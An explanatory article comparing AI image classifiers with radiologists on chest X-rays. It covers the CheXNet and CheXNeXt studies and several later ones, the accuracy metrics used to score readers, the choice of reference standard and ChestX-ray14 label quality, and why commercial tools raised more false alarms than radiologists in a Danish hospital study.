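# AI Models and Radiologists on Chest X-rays: Where Models Match or Exceed Experts and Where Experts Remain Better

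## What is compared when a model and a doctor read the same image?

Automated image reading uses machine-learning models, programs that learn a task from examples, to find signs of disease in medical images such as X-rays and photographs of the eye. Researchers usually test a model by giving it and doctors the same images, then counting how often each matches the answer the study treats as correct. For chest X-rays, the doctors are mostly radiologists, who specialise in interpreting medical images.

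The comparison became famous in 2016, when Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, spoke at a conference in Toronto. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls him saying that "People should stop training radiologists now". Hinton expected machines to do the job better within five years, or ten at most. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he clarified in 2025 that he had meant only image analysis. Whether he was right even about that depends a good deal on how performance is measured.

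### The images and the diseases

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the chest onto a detector. Air-filled lung lets most of the beam through and looks dark, while bone and fluid absorb more of it and look pale. In pneumonia, an infection inflames the lung's air sacs and they fill with fluid and cells, so part of the lung looks white on the image. Radiologists call such a patch an airspace opacity. Bleeding, a tumour or fluid from a failing heart can also whiten the lung. Because the image is flat, the ribs, heart and vessels overlap and can hide a small patch.

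An X-ray therefore supports a diagnosis of pneumonia but cannot establish it alone. The American Thoracic Society's guideline, *Diagnosis and Management of Community-acquired Pneumonia* (2025), requires signs and symptoms of illness plus confirmation on an image. The symptoms also occur in many other conditions, and the X-ray can be wrong. The guideline committee pooled 11 studies of 939 patients who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, which builds a three-dimensional picture from many X-rays. Judged against CT, the chest X-ray detected a median of 70% of pneumonias (range across studies, 16% to 94%) and correctly ruled out pneumonia in a median of 55% of patients without it. Doctors often ordered the CT because the X-ray was inconclusive, so these figures may not hold for ordinary cases.

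Doctors who can examine the patient also revise their diagnoses. *Diagnostic discordance and differential diagnoses of community-acquired pneumonia in the emergency department* (Simon, Fuge and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,385 adults whom emergency doctors in Hannover had diagnosed with pneumonia. About half still had that diagnosis when they left hospital. Of the other 722, 150 turned out to have a heart condition and 95 a kidney condition. In *Accuracy of the diagnosis of pneumonia in Canadian pediatric emergency departments*, emergency doctors diagnosed typical bacterial pneumonia in 51% of 247 children with cough and fever, while an expert panel diagnosed it in 18%.

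Diabetic retinopathy is the other disease on which researchers have often tested models against doctors. High blood sugar damages the small vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, causing leaks and bleeds that show up in a photograph. Ophthalmologists and trained graders, not radiologists, read these photographs. They stage the disease largely by what they can see, so the photograph comes much closer to being enough for a diagnosis than a chest X-ray does for pneumonia.

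### How a classifier arrives at a probability

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and puts out a number between 0 and 1. Between the two lie millions of adjustable values, called weights. During training, the computer runs a labelled image through the network, measures how far the output was from the label, and shifts the weights slightly to shrink the error. It does this over and over. For a label *y* (1 for pneumonia, 0 for none) and an output *p*, a common measure of error is

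L = −w₊ · y · log *p* − w₋ · (1 − y) · log(1 − *p*)

If a patient has pneumonia, the loss before weighting is 0.11 for an output of 0.9 and 2.3 for an output of 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) sets w₊ to the share of training images without pneumonia and w₋ to the share with it. This gives the few images with pneumonia the same total weight as the many without it.

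Training takes a great many images. Hofmeister, Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Validating the accuracy of deep learning for the diagnosis of pneumonia*, started with a network that had already learned from everyday photographs, gave it a single new output for pneumonia, and used 700,555 frontal chest X-rays. They trained on 85% of these, chose the best version of the model with another 10%, and held back 5% for a test. The images came from three public collections, whose sizes Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, give in full:

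- ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health: 112,120 X-rays of 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 diseases that software extracted from the radiologists' reports.
- CheXpert, from Stanford: 224,316 X-rays of 65,240 patients, with each of 14 findings marked positive, negative or uncertain, again by software reading the reports.
- MIMIC-CXR, from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston: 377,110 X-rays with 227,835 full reports, from which researchers extract labels of their own.

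### Keeping score

Hofmeister and colleagues then tried their model on patients who had come to hospital with suspected pneumonia. One group was a consecutive sample (everyone eligible over a period, with no picking) of 200 people over 65 in Geneva. An expert panel decided afterwards who had really had pneumonia. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| | Panel: pneumonia | Panel: no pneumonia |
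|---|---|---|
| Model: yes | 99 | 24 |
| Model: no | 34 | 43 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases called positive, here 99 of 133, or 74%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases called negative, 43 of 67, or 64%. The positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that were correct, 99 of 123, or 80%.

The model produced probabilities, and someone had to choose the threshold, called the operating point, above which a probability counts as a yes. Lowering the threshold catches more pneumonias but causes more false alarms. A ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) for every possible threshold. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a random diseased case gets a higher score than a random healthy one, so guessing would give 0.5. The Geneva patients make 133 × 67 = 8,911 pairs of one diseased and one healthy case, and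 the model's AUC of 0.74 means it put about 74% of them in the right order.

An AUC can be calculated without choosing a threshold, but a hospital needs one to turn a model's scores into yes-or-no findings. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, examined a system whose manufacturer had fixed the threshold at 0.50 for every finding. A radiologist who answers yes or no also has just one operating point. Hofmeister and colleagues had to use radiologists' answers on a scale of three or four degrees of certainty to draw even a rough curve for them.

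Two further measures squeeze the table into one number. With TP and TN for the true positives and negatives and FP and FN for the false ones,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)]

F1 is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value. MCC, the Matthews correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for a reader no better than chance. For the model, F1 is 198/256 = 0.77 and MCC is 3,441/9,187 = 0.37. The same arithmetic for the other readers of the Geneva X-rays gives:

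| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | F1 | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 74% | 64% | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Radiologist 1 | 70% | 87% | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Radiologist 2 | 68% | 78% | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| Emergency physicians | 77% | 39% | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| Someone who always answers yes | 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0 (by convention) |

The model scores slightly higher than radiologist 2 on F1 but lower on MCC. Their accuracy is the same, at 71%, and none of the differences in AUC between the model and the radiologists was statistically significant. Answering yes for every patient, without looking at the X-ray, gives a higher F1 than the model or any of the radiologists achieved, because F1 ignores true negatives and two thirds of these patients were ill.

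How common the disease is matters just as much. If the model kept its sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 5% of patients had pneumonia, its positive predictive value would drop from 80% to about 10%, and its F1 score to about 0.17. F1 scores are therefore not comparable across studies with different mixes of patients.

### What counts as the right answer

All of these numbers depend on the reference standard, the answer that a study counts as correct. The easiest standard to obtain is the old radiology report, which software searches for the names of findings. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Accuracy of an Artificial Intelligence Tool for Pulmonary Abnormalities*, which compared the product ChestEye with chest radiologists in São Paulo, took its standard from those radiologists' reports in this way. The radiologist who wrote the report is then correct by definition, and the model can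 at best match that radiologist.

The advantage shifts to the model when it is compared with new doctors and was trained on labels from the same source as the test labels, because it has learned those hospitals' reporting habits, including their mistakes. On the images that Hofmeister and colleagues held back from their three collections, their model reached an AUC of 0.985. Against an expert panel that had CT scans, laboratory results and knowledge of how each illness developed, it reached 0.74 in both Geneva and a second group from Paris. The hospitals and patients also changed, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the new standard. But senior radiologists reading the same X-rays were right only 71% to 76% of the time, which suggests that the 0.985 mostly reflected how well the model predicted reports.

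A panel of specialists costs more. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) combined the judgements of five chest radiologists, each with at least ten years' experience. They used a panel because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends on what a radiologist recommended. Panel members still often disagree. In *Doctor's Orders*, an evaluation of commercial chest X-ray software, 203 of 477 patients needed a second, joint reading because the first readers had differed.

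Panels also have habits. When radiologists re-graded 50 knee X-rays for arthritis in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), their average grade was 1.43, against 1.22 in the original labels. Nobody can tell from those data whether the old labels were wrong or the new panel was just stricter. Before conferring, its members agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A reader who trained alongside such a panel will score well against it, and an equally good reader from a stricter or laxer school will lose points. The vote can help a model too. A model that has learned from thousands of radiologists' reports probably resembles their average, and so does a majority vote, more than any single radiologist does. If the panel sees nothing except the X-ray, though, a model that picks up a pneumonia they all missed earns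 a false positive. (In retinal studies, specialists sometimes argue each disagreement out, which goes by the name of adjudication.)

The remaining option is an independent test, usually CT for the chest. With CT as the reference, no reader scores better by sharing a panel's habits. But CT reveals things that no one could see on an X-ray, such as very small nodules, and counting those as misses lowers every X-ray reader's score. Basar and colleagues therefore counted only the CT findings that radiologists also judged visible on the X-ray, so their reference still depends partly on human judgement. This restriction may make a large difference to the results. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, tested version 1 of the same software, hChestXR, against ordinary CT reports. It found 63% of nodules and masses,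 compared with 77% in the study by Basar and colleagues, and 58% of cases of fluid in the lungs (pulmonary oedema), compared with 74%. The patients also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Both studies also left out everyone whose doctor saw no need for a CT.

Laboratory tests are of limited help in diagnosing pneumonia because tests for microbes miss many infections. When a reference diagnosis does draw on blood results and the course of the illness, a doctor who knows the patient has an advantage over a model that sees only the image. But the emergency physicians in the study by Hofmeister and colleagues had the clinical information and still came last.

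### Better than which radiologists, and on which cases?

"Better than radiologists" can mean better than the average radiologist, better than every radiologist, or better on every kind of case. People often confuse these meanings. CheXNet had an F1 of 0.435 for pneumonia, above the four radiologists' average of 0.387 but below the best radiologist's 0.442. The model in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

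A model can be more accurate than a doctor on every finding and still be wrong about many patients the doctor reads correctly. Damar and Yaman compared hChestXR with one emergency physician on 920 patients, and the software was more accurate on all eight findings. Of 65 cases of pneumothorax, air that has escaped around the lung, both readers found 28, the software alone found 31, the physician alone found 5, and both missed one. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the physician alone caught a quarter of the cases. The physician was not a radiologist and had no clinical information, so the figures don't show what a radiologist would add. Some of the difference is surely luck, because any two imperfect readers will sometimes miss different things. The cases only the physician caught are of practical use only if someone can tell in advance which cases those will be.

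Complementarity is the case in which a doctor and a model together do better than either alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as

L_team < min(L_human, L_AI)

where each L is the error over a set of cases. The bar is higher than it looks, because a team that beats the doctor but not the model fails it. Yet a poor team can pass, if doctor and model are each worse still. And one can check the inequality only afterwards, with the right answers in hand. An average over all cases can also conceal a group of patients for whom the team does worse. Nor does complementarity come free with teamwork. A review of 106 experiments from many fields, which MIT Sloan summarises, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

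A doctor and a model can do better together than either alone only if each has something the other lacks. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) traces this potential to differences in information and in capability. For the doctor, these differences correspond roughly to side information and data limits.

Side information is whatever the doctor knows about the patient that the model is not given. Agarwal and colleagues call it contextual information, and in their experiment it comprised the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, the patient's vital signs and the laboratory results. Earlier images are also side information. Data limits are weaknesses that come from the model's training data: too few examples of a condition, wrong labels, or patients unlike those the model is later used on. Training on more X-rays of a rare disease may improve a model that had too few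 cases, but it does not supply missing side information. If the same white patch appears in a patient with three days of fever and in one with swollen ankles and a long history of heart failure, a model given only the images still lacks those facts, however many X-rays it was trained on.

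## On which chest X-ray findings have specialised models matched or exceeded radiologists?

Most published comparisons give radiologists only the X-ray, without the other patient information they would normally have, which is even-handed but unlike hospital practice. In these comparisons, models built for chest X-rays have matched radiologists on most of the findings tested and clearly beaten them on few. Pneumonia has received the most attention, largely because of one 2017 paper.

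### CheXNet

CheXNet, which Rajpurkar and colleagues built at Stanford, is a convolutional network. It slides small filters over the image, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers, so later layers can respond to larger and more complicated shapes. CheXNet has 121 layers and uses the DenseNet design, in which each layer receives the output of every earlier layer in its block. The team trained it on 98,637 images from ChestX-ray14, used another 6,351 to choose the best version, and kept 420 for the test. They shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels.

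Four Stanford radiologists, one of them a chest specialist, read the same 420 images. They had 4, 7, 25 and 28 years of experience, and knew nothing about the patients or how common each disease was in the set.

The study had no separate panel and no CT scans. Each reader's answers served in turn as the reference standard for the others. CheXNet's F1 of 0.435 is its average against the four radiologists, while a radiologist's score is the average against the other three and CheXNet. F1 stays the same if reader and reference swap places, so the published scores also reveal how well the radiologists agreed among themselves. If *x* is the average F1 between two radiologists, then

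(0.435 + 3*x*) / 4 = 0.387, which gives *x* ≈ 0.37

CheXNet agreed with the radiologists somewhat more than they agreed with one another. This does not show that it diagnosed pneumonia more accurately, because nobody checked which patients had pneumonia. A network trained on many radiologists' reports also has an advantage when the test measures agreement with individual radiologists or with a panel's vote.

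The researchers tested the difference by recalculating the scores on 10,000 random samples drawn from the 420 images. They estimated CheXNet's lead at 0.051 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.084), though the two published averages differ by 0.048. The interval barely excludes zero, and it accounts only for chance in the choice of images, not in the choice of radiologists. The four radiologists' scores ranged from 0.356 to 0.442, so a different four could easily have changed the outcome.

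Rajpurkar and colleagues point out that the model and the radiologists had no patient histories and saw only frontal X-rays, although up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need a lateral view. They write that a history of fever and cough can let a radiologist call an abnormality pneumonia rather than use a vaguer term such as "infiltration" or "consolidation". ChestX-ray14 labels all three separately, so a cautious radiologist who marked "consolidation" but not "pneumonia" may have lost points.

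### The quarrel over the labels

In December 2017, weeks after CheXNet appeared, the Australian radiologist Oakden-Rayner published a blog post on the problems of ChestX-ray14. *Big data, artificial intelligence, and structured reporting* reprints the post's grid of X-rays labelled as atelectasis, with wrong labels boxed in red and doubtful ones in orange. For a journal paper, *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), Oakden-Rayner examined samples of the images by eye. AuntMinnie's news report on the paper, *Study*, quotes the conclusion that the labels' positive predictive value was "typically quite low", even allowing for differences between radiologists, which means that many images labelled with a disease do not visibly show it.

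Oakden-Rayner also asked whether "pneumonia" here means an appearance on the image or an illness in the patient, as HackerNoon's *Will the computer see you now* puts it. A radiologist writing a report in a hospital may well know about the patient's fever, and the label then records something that no one could see from the image alone. In the Stanford group's next dataset, *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019), 4,576 training studies have a positive label for pneumonia and 15,658 have an uncertain one, which gives an idea of the scale of the problem.

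*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2022) reports that random label errors do fairly little harm to a network's performance, but errors that depend on the disease or the image content do more. Software that extracts labels from radiology reports can easily make this second kind of error. Irvin and colleagues give the example of "cannot exclude pneumothorax", which a simple rule classifies as negative because it contains the word "exclude". Radiologists presumably use such phrases most often when findings are faint or borderline, so the errors would be more common among the hardest cases.

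The Stanford group largely conceded the point. Irvin and colleagues tested the labelling method behind ChestX-ray14 on 1,000 Stanford reports that two radiologists had annotated. It scored an F1 of 0.66 for detecting mentions of pneumonia, against 0.99 for their own software, and 0.25 against 0.82 for recognising that a mention was uncertain. The comparison favoured their software, which they had developed on reports from the same hospital. They called it "problematic" to rank models on ChestX-ray14, and they thanked Oakden-Rayner in the acknowledgements. Shravya Shetty of Google, whose team also used the dataset, called its labels "noisy" in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

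CheXNet's AUC of 0.768 for pneumonia was measured against the software's labels, so it shares their faults. The comparison with the four radiologists avoids this problem because it used the readers' own answers, and bad training labels probably hurt the model's performance more than they helped it. The uncertainty about what "pneumonia" means affects both results.

Later reviews have overstated the early results. Matsuo and colleagues write that CheXNet outperformed radiologists with an AUC of 0.768 against 0.71, but 0.71 is an earlier model's AUC, and the CheXNet paper reports none for radiologists. Zhu, Bak and Gao (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pneumonia*, list CheXNet's successor as outperforming radiologists on pneumonia, but the original study found no significant difference.

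### Pneumonia after CheXNet

That successor, CheXNeXt, averages ten networks with the same 121-layer design. In *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2018) accepted that some of the ChestX-ray14 labels were wrong and tried to correct them. They trained a first batch of networks, used these to relabel the training images, and trained the final networks on the new labels. An image counted as positive if either its original label or the first networks' label was positive. The new labels improved the model on 11 findings and made it worse on three. But the procedure could only add disease labels, so it left in place the false positives that Oakden-Rayner had complained about most.

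The test was better than CheXNet's. Three specialists in chest imaging set the reference standard by majority vote, and nine other radiologists from three institutions, including three senior trainees, read the 420 images. For pneumonia, the model's AUC was 0.851 and the radiologists' was 0.823. The interval around the difference runs from −0.087 to 0.125, so the study could not distinguish a tie from a modest advantage for either side. The radiologists' AUC is an estimate because they answered only yes or no, and the researchers had to fit a curve through nine points, one for each radiologist.

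Both pneumonia results rest on what radiologists see in an X-ray. Hofmeister and colleagues instead used a panel that knew how each illness had turned out. In their second group, 230 patients with suspected pneumonia at four Paris hospitals, the ranking was much the same as in Geneva:

| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, X-ray | 72.1% | 73.3% | 72.6% |
| Radiologist, X-ray | 67.9% | 75.6% | 70.9% |
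| Emergency physicians, X-ray | 61.4% | 65.6% | 63.0% |
| Radiologist, CT | 87.1% | 93.3% | 89.6% |

The model's AUC was significantly higher than the emergency physicians' and, as in Geneva, did not differ significantly from the radiologist's. The radiologist had classified pneumonia in each patient as definite, probable, possible or excluded, and Hofmeister and colleagues first counted "possible" as no pneumonia. When they counted it as pneumonia instead, the radiologist performed significantly worse than the model.

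The results in the CT row are less encouraging for both models and radiologists. The panel had seen the CT scans, which would have helped any reader, but its lead of 17 percentage points over the model suggests that much of the missing information isn't in the X-ray. An earlier meta-analysis, which Hofmeister and colleagues cite, reported an AUC of 0.99 for pneumonia models, but it used radiologists' diagnoses as the standard.

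In a Toronto study, a model outperformed radiologists on the narrower task of distinguishing COVID-19 from other viral pneumonia and normal lungs. *Differentiation of COVID-19 from other types of viral pneumonia and severity scoring* (Enshaei, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) used X-rays from 808 patients with COVID-19, 936 with another viral pneumonia and 803 with normal lungs. Positive PCR tests, which detect a virus by its genetic material, confirmed the diagnoses in the first two groups. The model classified 76.4% of the images correctly, compared with 71.8% for the majority vote of four experienced radiologists who had no clinical information. The gap was wider for COVID-19 alone, with F1 scores of 0.741 for the model and 0.613 for the radiologists.

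The dates of the images make this lead hard to interpret. All the COVID-19 images date from 2020 or 2021, and all the images in the other two groups date from 2019 or earlier. The COVID-19 images came from isolation wards, intensive care and bedside machines. A network trained on the same hospital's images could pick up traces of the equipment or the year, which a radiologist would be unlikely to use. Enshaei and colleagues cite models that still recognised COVID-19 after researchers had blanked out the lungs, but they report that their own network also performed well on public datasets from elsewhere. In the earlier COVID-19 comparisons they review, some models did worse than radiologists, some did as well, and some did better.

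Zhu and colleagues conclude from recent work that imaging models surpass radiologists "in some cases", but their table gives reason for caution about pneumonia on X-rays. Two newer models in it have AUCs of about 0.96 on test sets from collections of 5,856 images, while the one X-ray model whose developers also ran a prospective pilot, on patients as they came in, has 0.79. Models tend to score lower in studies with better reference standards and more typical patients. Radiologists also score lower in these studies, so the two remain about level.

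### The other findings

Rajpurkar and colleagues compared CheXNeXt with radiologists on 14 findings. They chose the images to include at least 50 examples of each finding, according to the original labels, and widened the confidence intervals to 99.6% to account for the 14 tests.

| Finding | Radiologists' AUC | Model's AUC | Difference (99.6% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.053 (0.003 to 0.101) |
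| Consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or cells) | 0.841 | 0.893 | 0.052 (−0.001 to 0.101) |
| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | 0.028 (−0.087 to 0.125) |
| Mass | 0.886 | 0.909 | 0.024 (−0.041 to 0.080) |
| Pleural thickening | 0.779 | 0.798 | 0.019 (−0.056 to 0.094) |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.910 | 0.924 | 0.015 (−0.038 to 0.060) |
| Pneumothorax | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.004 (−0.040 to 0.051) |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 0.900 | 0.901 | 0.000 (−0.042 to 0.040) |
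| Nodule | 0.899 | 0.894 | −0.005 (−0.058 to 0.044) |
| Infiltration | 0.734 | 0.721 | −0.013 (−0.107 to 0.067) |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.888 | 0.831 | −0.057 (−0.113 to −0.007) |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.897 | 0.806 | −0.091 (−0.198 to 0.016) |
| Hiatal hernia (stomach pushed up into the chest) | 0.985 | 0.851 | −0.133 (−0.236 to −0.055) |
| Emphysema (damaged, overinflated lungs) | 0.911 | 0.704 | −0.208 (−0.508 to −0.003) |

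The model did better than the radiologists on atelectasis and worse on cardiomegaly, hernia and emphysema. The study could not establish a difference on the other ten findings. The model and radiologists seem to perform equally well on effusion and pneumothorax, but the study came close to showing an advantage for the model on consolidation, and the radiologists may be better on fibrosis. The researchers suggest that emphysema is hard for a network because it changes both lungs alike, with no single area that stands out. Hernia had the fewest training examples.

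At its chosen threshold, the model found 75% of masses with a specificity of 91%, while the fully qualified radiologists found 50% with a specificity of 93%. Much of that gap arose because the radiologists had often seen the growth but labelled it a "nodule", the term for a smaller one. When Rajpurkar and colleagues merged the two labels, sensitivity was 72% for the model and 67% for the radiologists.

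The reader comparison in *CheXpert* gave different results for two of these findings. Irvin and colleagues randomly selected studies from 500 patients in Stanford's archive, so each disease was about as common in the test set as in the archive. Five radiologists set the reference standard by majority vote, and three others were compared with the model. The model's ROC curve lay above all three radiologists for cardiomegaly, oedema and effusion, and above two of them for consolidation. All three radiologists did better than the model for atelectasis.

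Atelectasis was the only finding on which CheXNeXt beat the radiologists, and the only one on which the CheXpert model clearly did worse than them. For cardiomegaly, the change between the two studies was in the model's favour. Matsuo and colleagues use atelectasis as their example of a finding on which networks outperform radiologists, but that was not true on the CheXpert test. Differences in the training labels may explain part of the reversal. Cardiomegaly was rare in CheXNeXt's training images but was labelled positive in 12% of the CheXpert training studies, while atelectasis in CheXpert was labelled uncertain as often as positive. The two studies also used different readers and panels, and Irvin and colleagues ran no significance test, so chance could account for some of the reversal. Even where the CheXpert model beat each of the three radiologists, it did not beat their majority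 vote.

In *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models*, Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019) at Google tested models on pneumothorax, fracture, nodule or mass, and airspace opacity, a visible sign of pneumonia, rather than on pneumonia itself. Two members of the team, Steiner and Shetty (2019), explain in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* that they picked findings they could assess from the image alone. To set the reference standard, three radiologists discussed their disagreements online anonymously, so that seniority would not decide the outcome. Agreement rose from about 41% after the initial reading to almost 97% after discussion, according to Radiology Today's *AI Improves Chest X-Ray Interpretation*.

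The models had these AUCs on images from a hospital network in India and on images from ChestX-ray14:

| Finding | Indian hospitals | ChestX-ray14 |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Fracture | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Nodule or mass | 0.72 | 0.91 |

The Indian test set had a higher proportion of abnormal images than the hospitals normally see, so Majkowska and colleagues weighted each image to restore the usual mix. Steiner and Shetty describe the models as performing at the level of the four radiologists who read the same images, on all four findings and in both sets.

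This includes an AUC of 0.72 because a model can match radiologists without either being very accurate. The same four radiologists caught about 79% of the pneumothoraces in ChestX-ray14 but only 52% of those in the Indian images, which were probably harder. Steiner and Shetty add that the model often found abnormalities that radiologists consistently missed, and vice versa.

### Sorting abnormal from normal

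The largest lead over radiologists comes from a simpler task, separating normal X-rays from those with lung cancer, tuberculosis, pneumonia or pneumothorax. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2019) trained a network to do this in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning–Based Automated Detection Algorithm*. Several of the researchers worked in Seoul hospitals and others at Lunit, a company that develops such software. The team put far more work into their labels than the makers of ChestX-ray14 had. Radiologists checked all of the nearly 100,000 images, removed almost 9,000 whose labels did not fit, and marked where the disease was on about a third of the abnormal ones.

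Fifteen physicians then read a set of new images. The algorithm's AUC was 0.983, against 0.932 for five chest radiologists, 0.896 for five general radiologists and 0.814 for five physicians from other specialties. It performed significantly better than 14 of the 15 individually. CT supported the reference standard except for pneumothorax, so the algorithm's higher score doesn't just reflect agreement with a panel's reading habits. The algorithm also correctly located a faint pneumonia, visible on CT, that all 15 physicians had missed on the X-ray.

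But several features of the test favoured the algorithm. The images came from the hospital that had supplied its training data, though from a later period. Every abnormal X-ray showed exactly one of the four diseases, whereas X-rays in routine practice also show old scars, heart failure and several abnormalities at once. When Hwang and colleagues took the algorithm's highest-scoring disease as its diagnosis for each abnormal image, it was right 69% of the time overall: 95% for pneumothorax, 73% for pneumonia and only 21% for tuberculosis. They attributed the errors to how similar the three diseases other than pneumothorax look on an X-ray.

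The choice of threshold also mattered more than the AUC would suggest. At the more sensitive of its two settings, the algorithm caught 91% of the abnormal images with no false alarms, while the chest radiologists caught 88% with a specificity of 95%. At the stricter setting it caught 85%, fewer than the radiologists, and would have missed the faint pneumonia, which scored 0.37 against a threshold of 0.46. On a set of French images, the sensitive setting wrongly flagged 43% of the normal X-rays, although the AUC there was still 0.973.

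### The comparisons side by side

| Study | Findings | Readers | Reference standard | Result for the model | Information given to readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajpurkar and colleagues (CheXNet) | Pneumonia | 4 radiologists | The other readers' answers | F1 0.435 against 0.387 | Frontal X-ray only |
| Rajpurkar and colleagues (CheXNeXt) | 14 findings | 9 radiologists, 3 of them trainees | Vote of 3 chest specialists | Better on 1, worse on 3, no significant difference on 10 | Frontal X-ray only |
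| Irvin and colleagues | 5 findings | 3 radiologists | Vote of 5 radiologists | Above all 3 on cardiomegaly, oedema and effusion; above 2 on consolidation; below all 3 on atelectasis | X-rays only |
| Majkowska and colleagues | Airspace opacity, pneumothorax, nodule or mass, fracture | 4 radiologists | 3 radiologists after discussion | Level on all four | Frontal X-ray only |
| Hwang and colleagues | Any of 4 diseases, against normal | 10 radiologists, 5 other physicians | Radiologists' labels backed by CT, except for pneumothorax | AUC 0.983 against 0.932, 0.896 and 0.814 | X-ray; no clinical information mentioned |
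| Hofmeister and colleagues | Pneumonia | 3 radiologists, emergency physicians | Expert panel with CT, laboratory results and course of illness | Level with radiologists, above emergency physicians | Clinical information for the emergency physicians; none mentioned for the radiologists |
| Enshaei and colleagues | COVID-19, other viral pneumonia, normal | 4 radiologists, by vote | PCR; radiology report for normal images | 76.4% correct against 71.8% | X-ray only |

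Models do well most consistently on fluid and lung opacities. For oedema, effusion and consolidation, models each time matched radiologists in one study and outperformed most or all of them in another. Models also matched radiologists on airspace opacity in both Google test sets, and on pneumothorax in every comparison. They repeatedly matched radiologists on pneumonia when someone other than the competing readers set the reference standard. No finding in the table shows a statistically significant lead for models in two separate studies. Radiologists were clearly better on emphysema and hernia, but only one study tested these findings.

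Five of the seven models date from 2019 or earlier, and the technology has since improved. Strick, Garcia and Huang (2025), in *Reproducing and Improving CheXNet*, rebuilt the 2017 network and found others that scored higher on the same dataset. A current network might well outperform radiologists on some findings where older models only matched them, especially where the finding is easy to see and the early models had poor labels. Pneumonia detection probably has less room to improve, because every reader of the Paris X-rays did much worse than CT.

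## Why do models that do well in tests fall behind radiologists on some patients?

In most of the studies where models matched radiologists, researchers had selected the images and the radiologists had no other information about the patients. Louis Plesner, a trainee radiologist in Copenhagen, and his colleagues tested models under conditions closer to those in a hospital. They ran four commercial tools on the chest X-rays of 2,040 consecutive adults at four Danish hospitals and compared the results with the reports that 72 radiologists had written for the patients' doctors. According to RSNA's *Radiologists Outperformed AI in Identifying Lung Diseases on Chest X-ray* (2023), the radiologists did better overall, but only because they raised fewer false alarms.

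### Four products in four Danish hospitals

The patients had a median age of 72, and 669 had at least one of three findings: pneumothorax, pleural effusion or airspace disease (airspace opacities of any cause). Two chest radiologists, joined by a third when they disagreed, set the reference standard and could consult each patient's earlier and later imaging. Healio's *AI tools result in more false-positive findings on chest X-rays vs. radiologists* (2023) gives the figures for the tools, and the specificities below are calculated from its false-positive rates.

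| | Airspace disease | Pneumothorax | Pleural effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 393 | 78 | 365 |
| AUC, tools | 0.83–0.88 | 0.89–0.97 | 0.94–0.97 |
| Sensitivity, tools | 72–91% | 63–90% | 62–95% |
| Specificity, tools | 63–86% | 97.6–99.6% | 84–92% (three tools) |
| Specificity, radiologists' reports | 88% | 99.8% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value, tools | 37–55% | 60–86% | 56–84% |

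The tools and the radiologists' reports missed findings at similar rates. But a specificity gap of one or two percentage points matters a good deal when few patients have the disease. Radiologists wrongly reported a pneumothorax in about 4 of the 1,962 patients without one, while most of the tools did so in 22 to 47. When radiologists reported a pneumothorax, they were right 96% of the time.

A higher threshold would reduce false alarms but increase misses. No product had both the fewest misses and the fewest false alarms, and Plesner advised hospitals to test a product on their own patients before using it.

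The false alarms were concentrated in patients with several findings. The tools' specificity for airspace disease fell from 85–96% on X-rays with at most one finding to 27–69% on X-rays with four or more, so the worst tool marked airspace disease in almost three quarters of the patients who had four or more other findings but no airspace disease. Specificity for effusion fell from 95–100% to 65–92%, and specificity for pneumothorax fell only slightly. Patients with four or more findings are common in hospital and made up a quarter of everyone without airspace disease.

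Specificity was also generally lower on anteroposterior X-rays, where the beam enters from the front. Staff usually take these at the bedside with a mobile machine because the patient is too ill to stand. One of the four tools did not assess effusion on them.

The AI tools were more likely to miss small or vague findings. They caught 81% to 100% of larger findings, but 33% to 61% of vague airspace disease and 9% to 94% of small pneumothoraces and effusions, depending on the tool. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Raises Doubt About AI Sensitivity for Smaller and Multiple Findings* notes that radiologists share this weakness.

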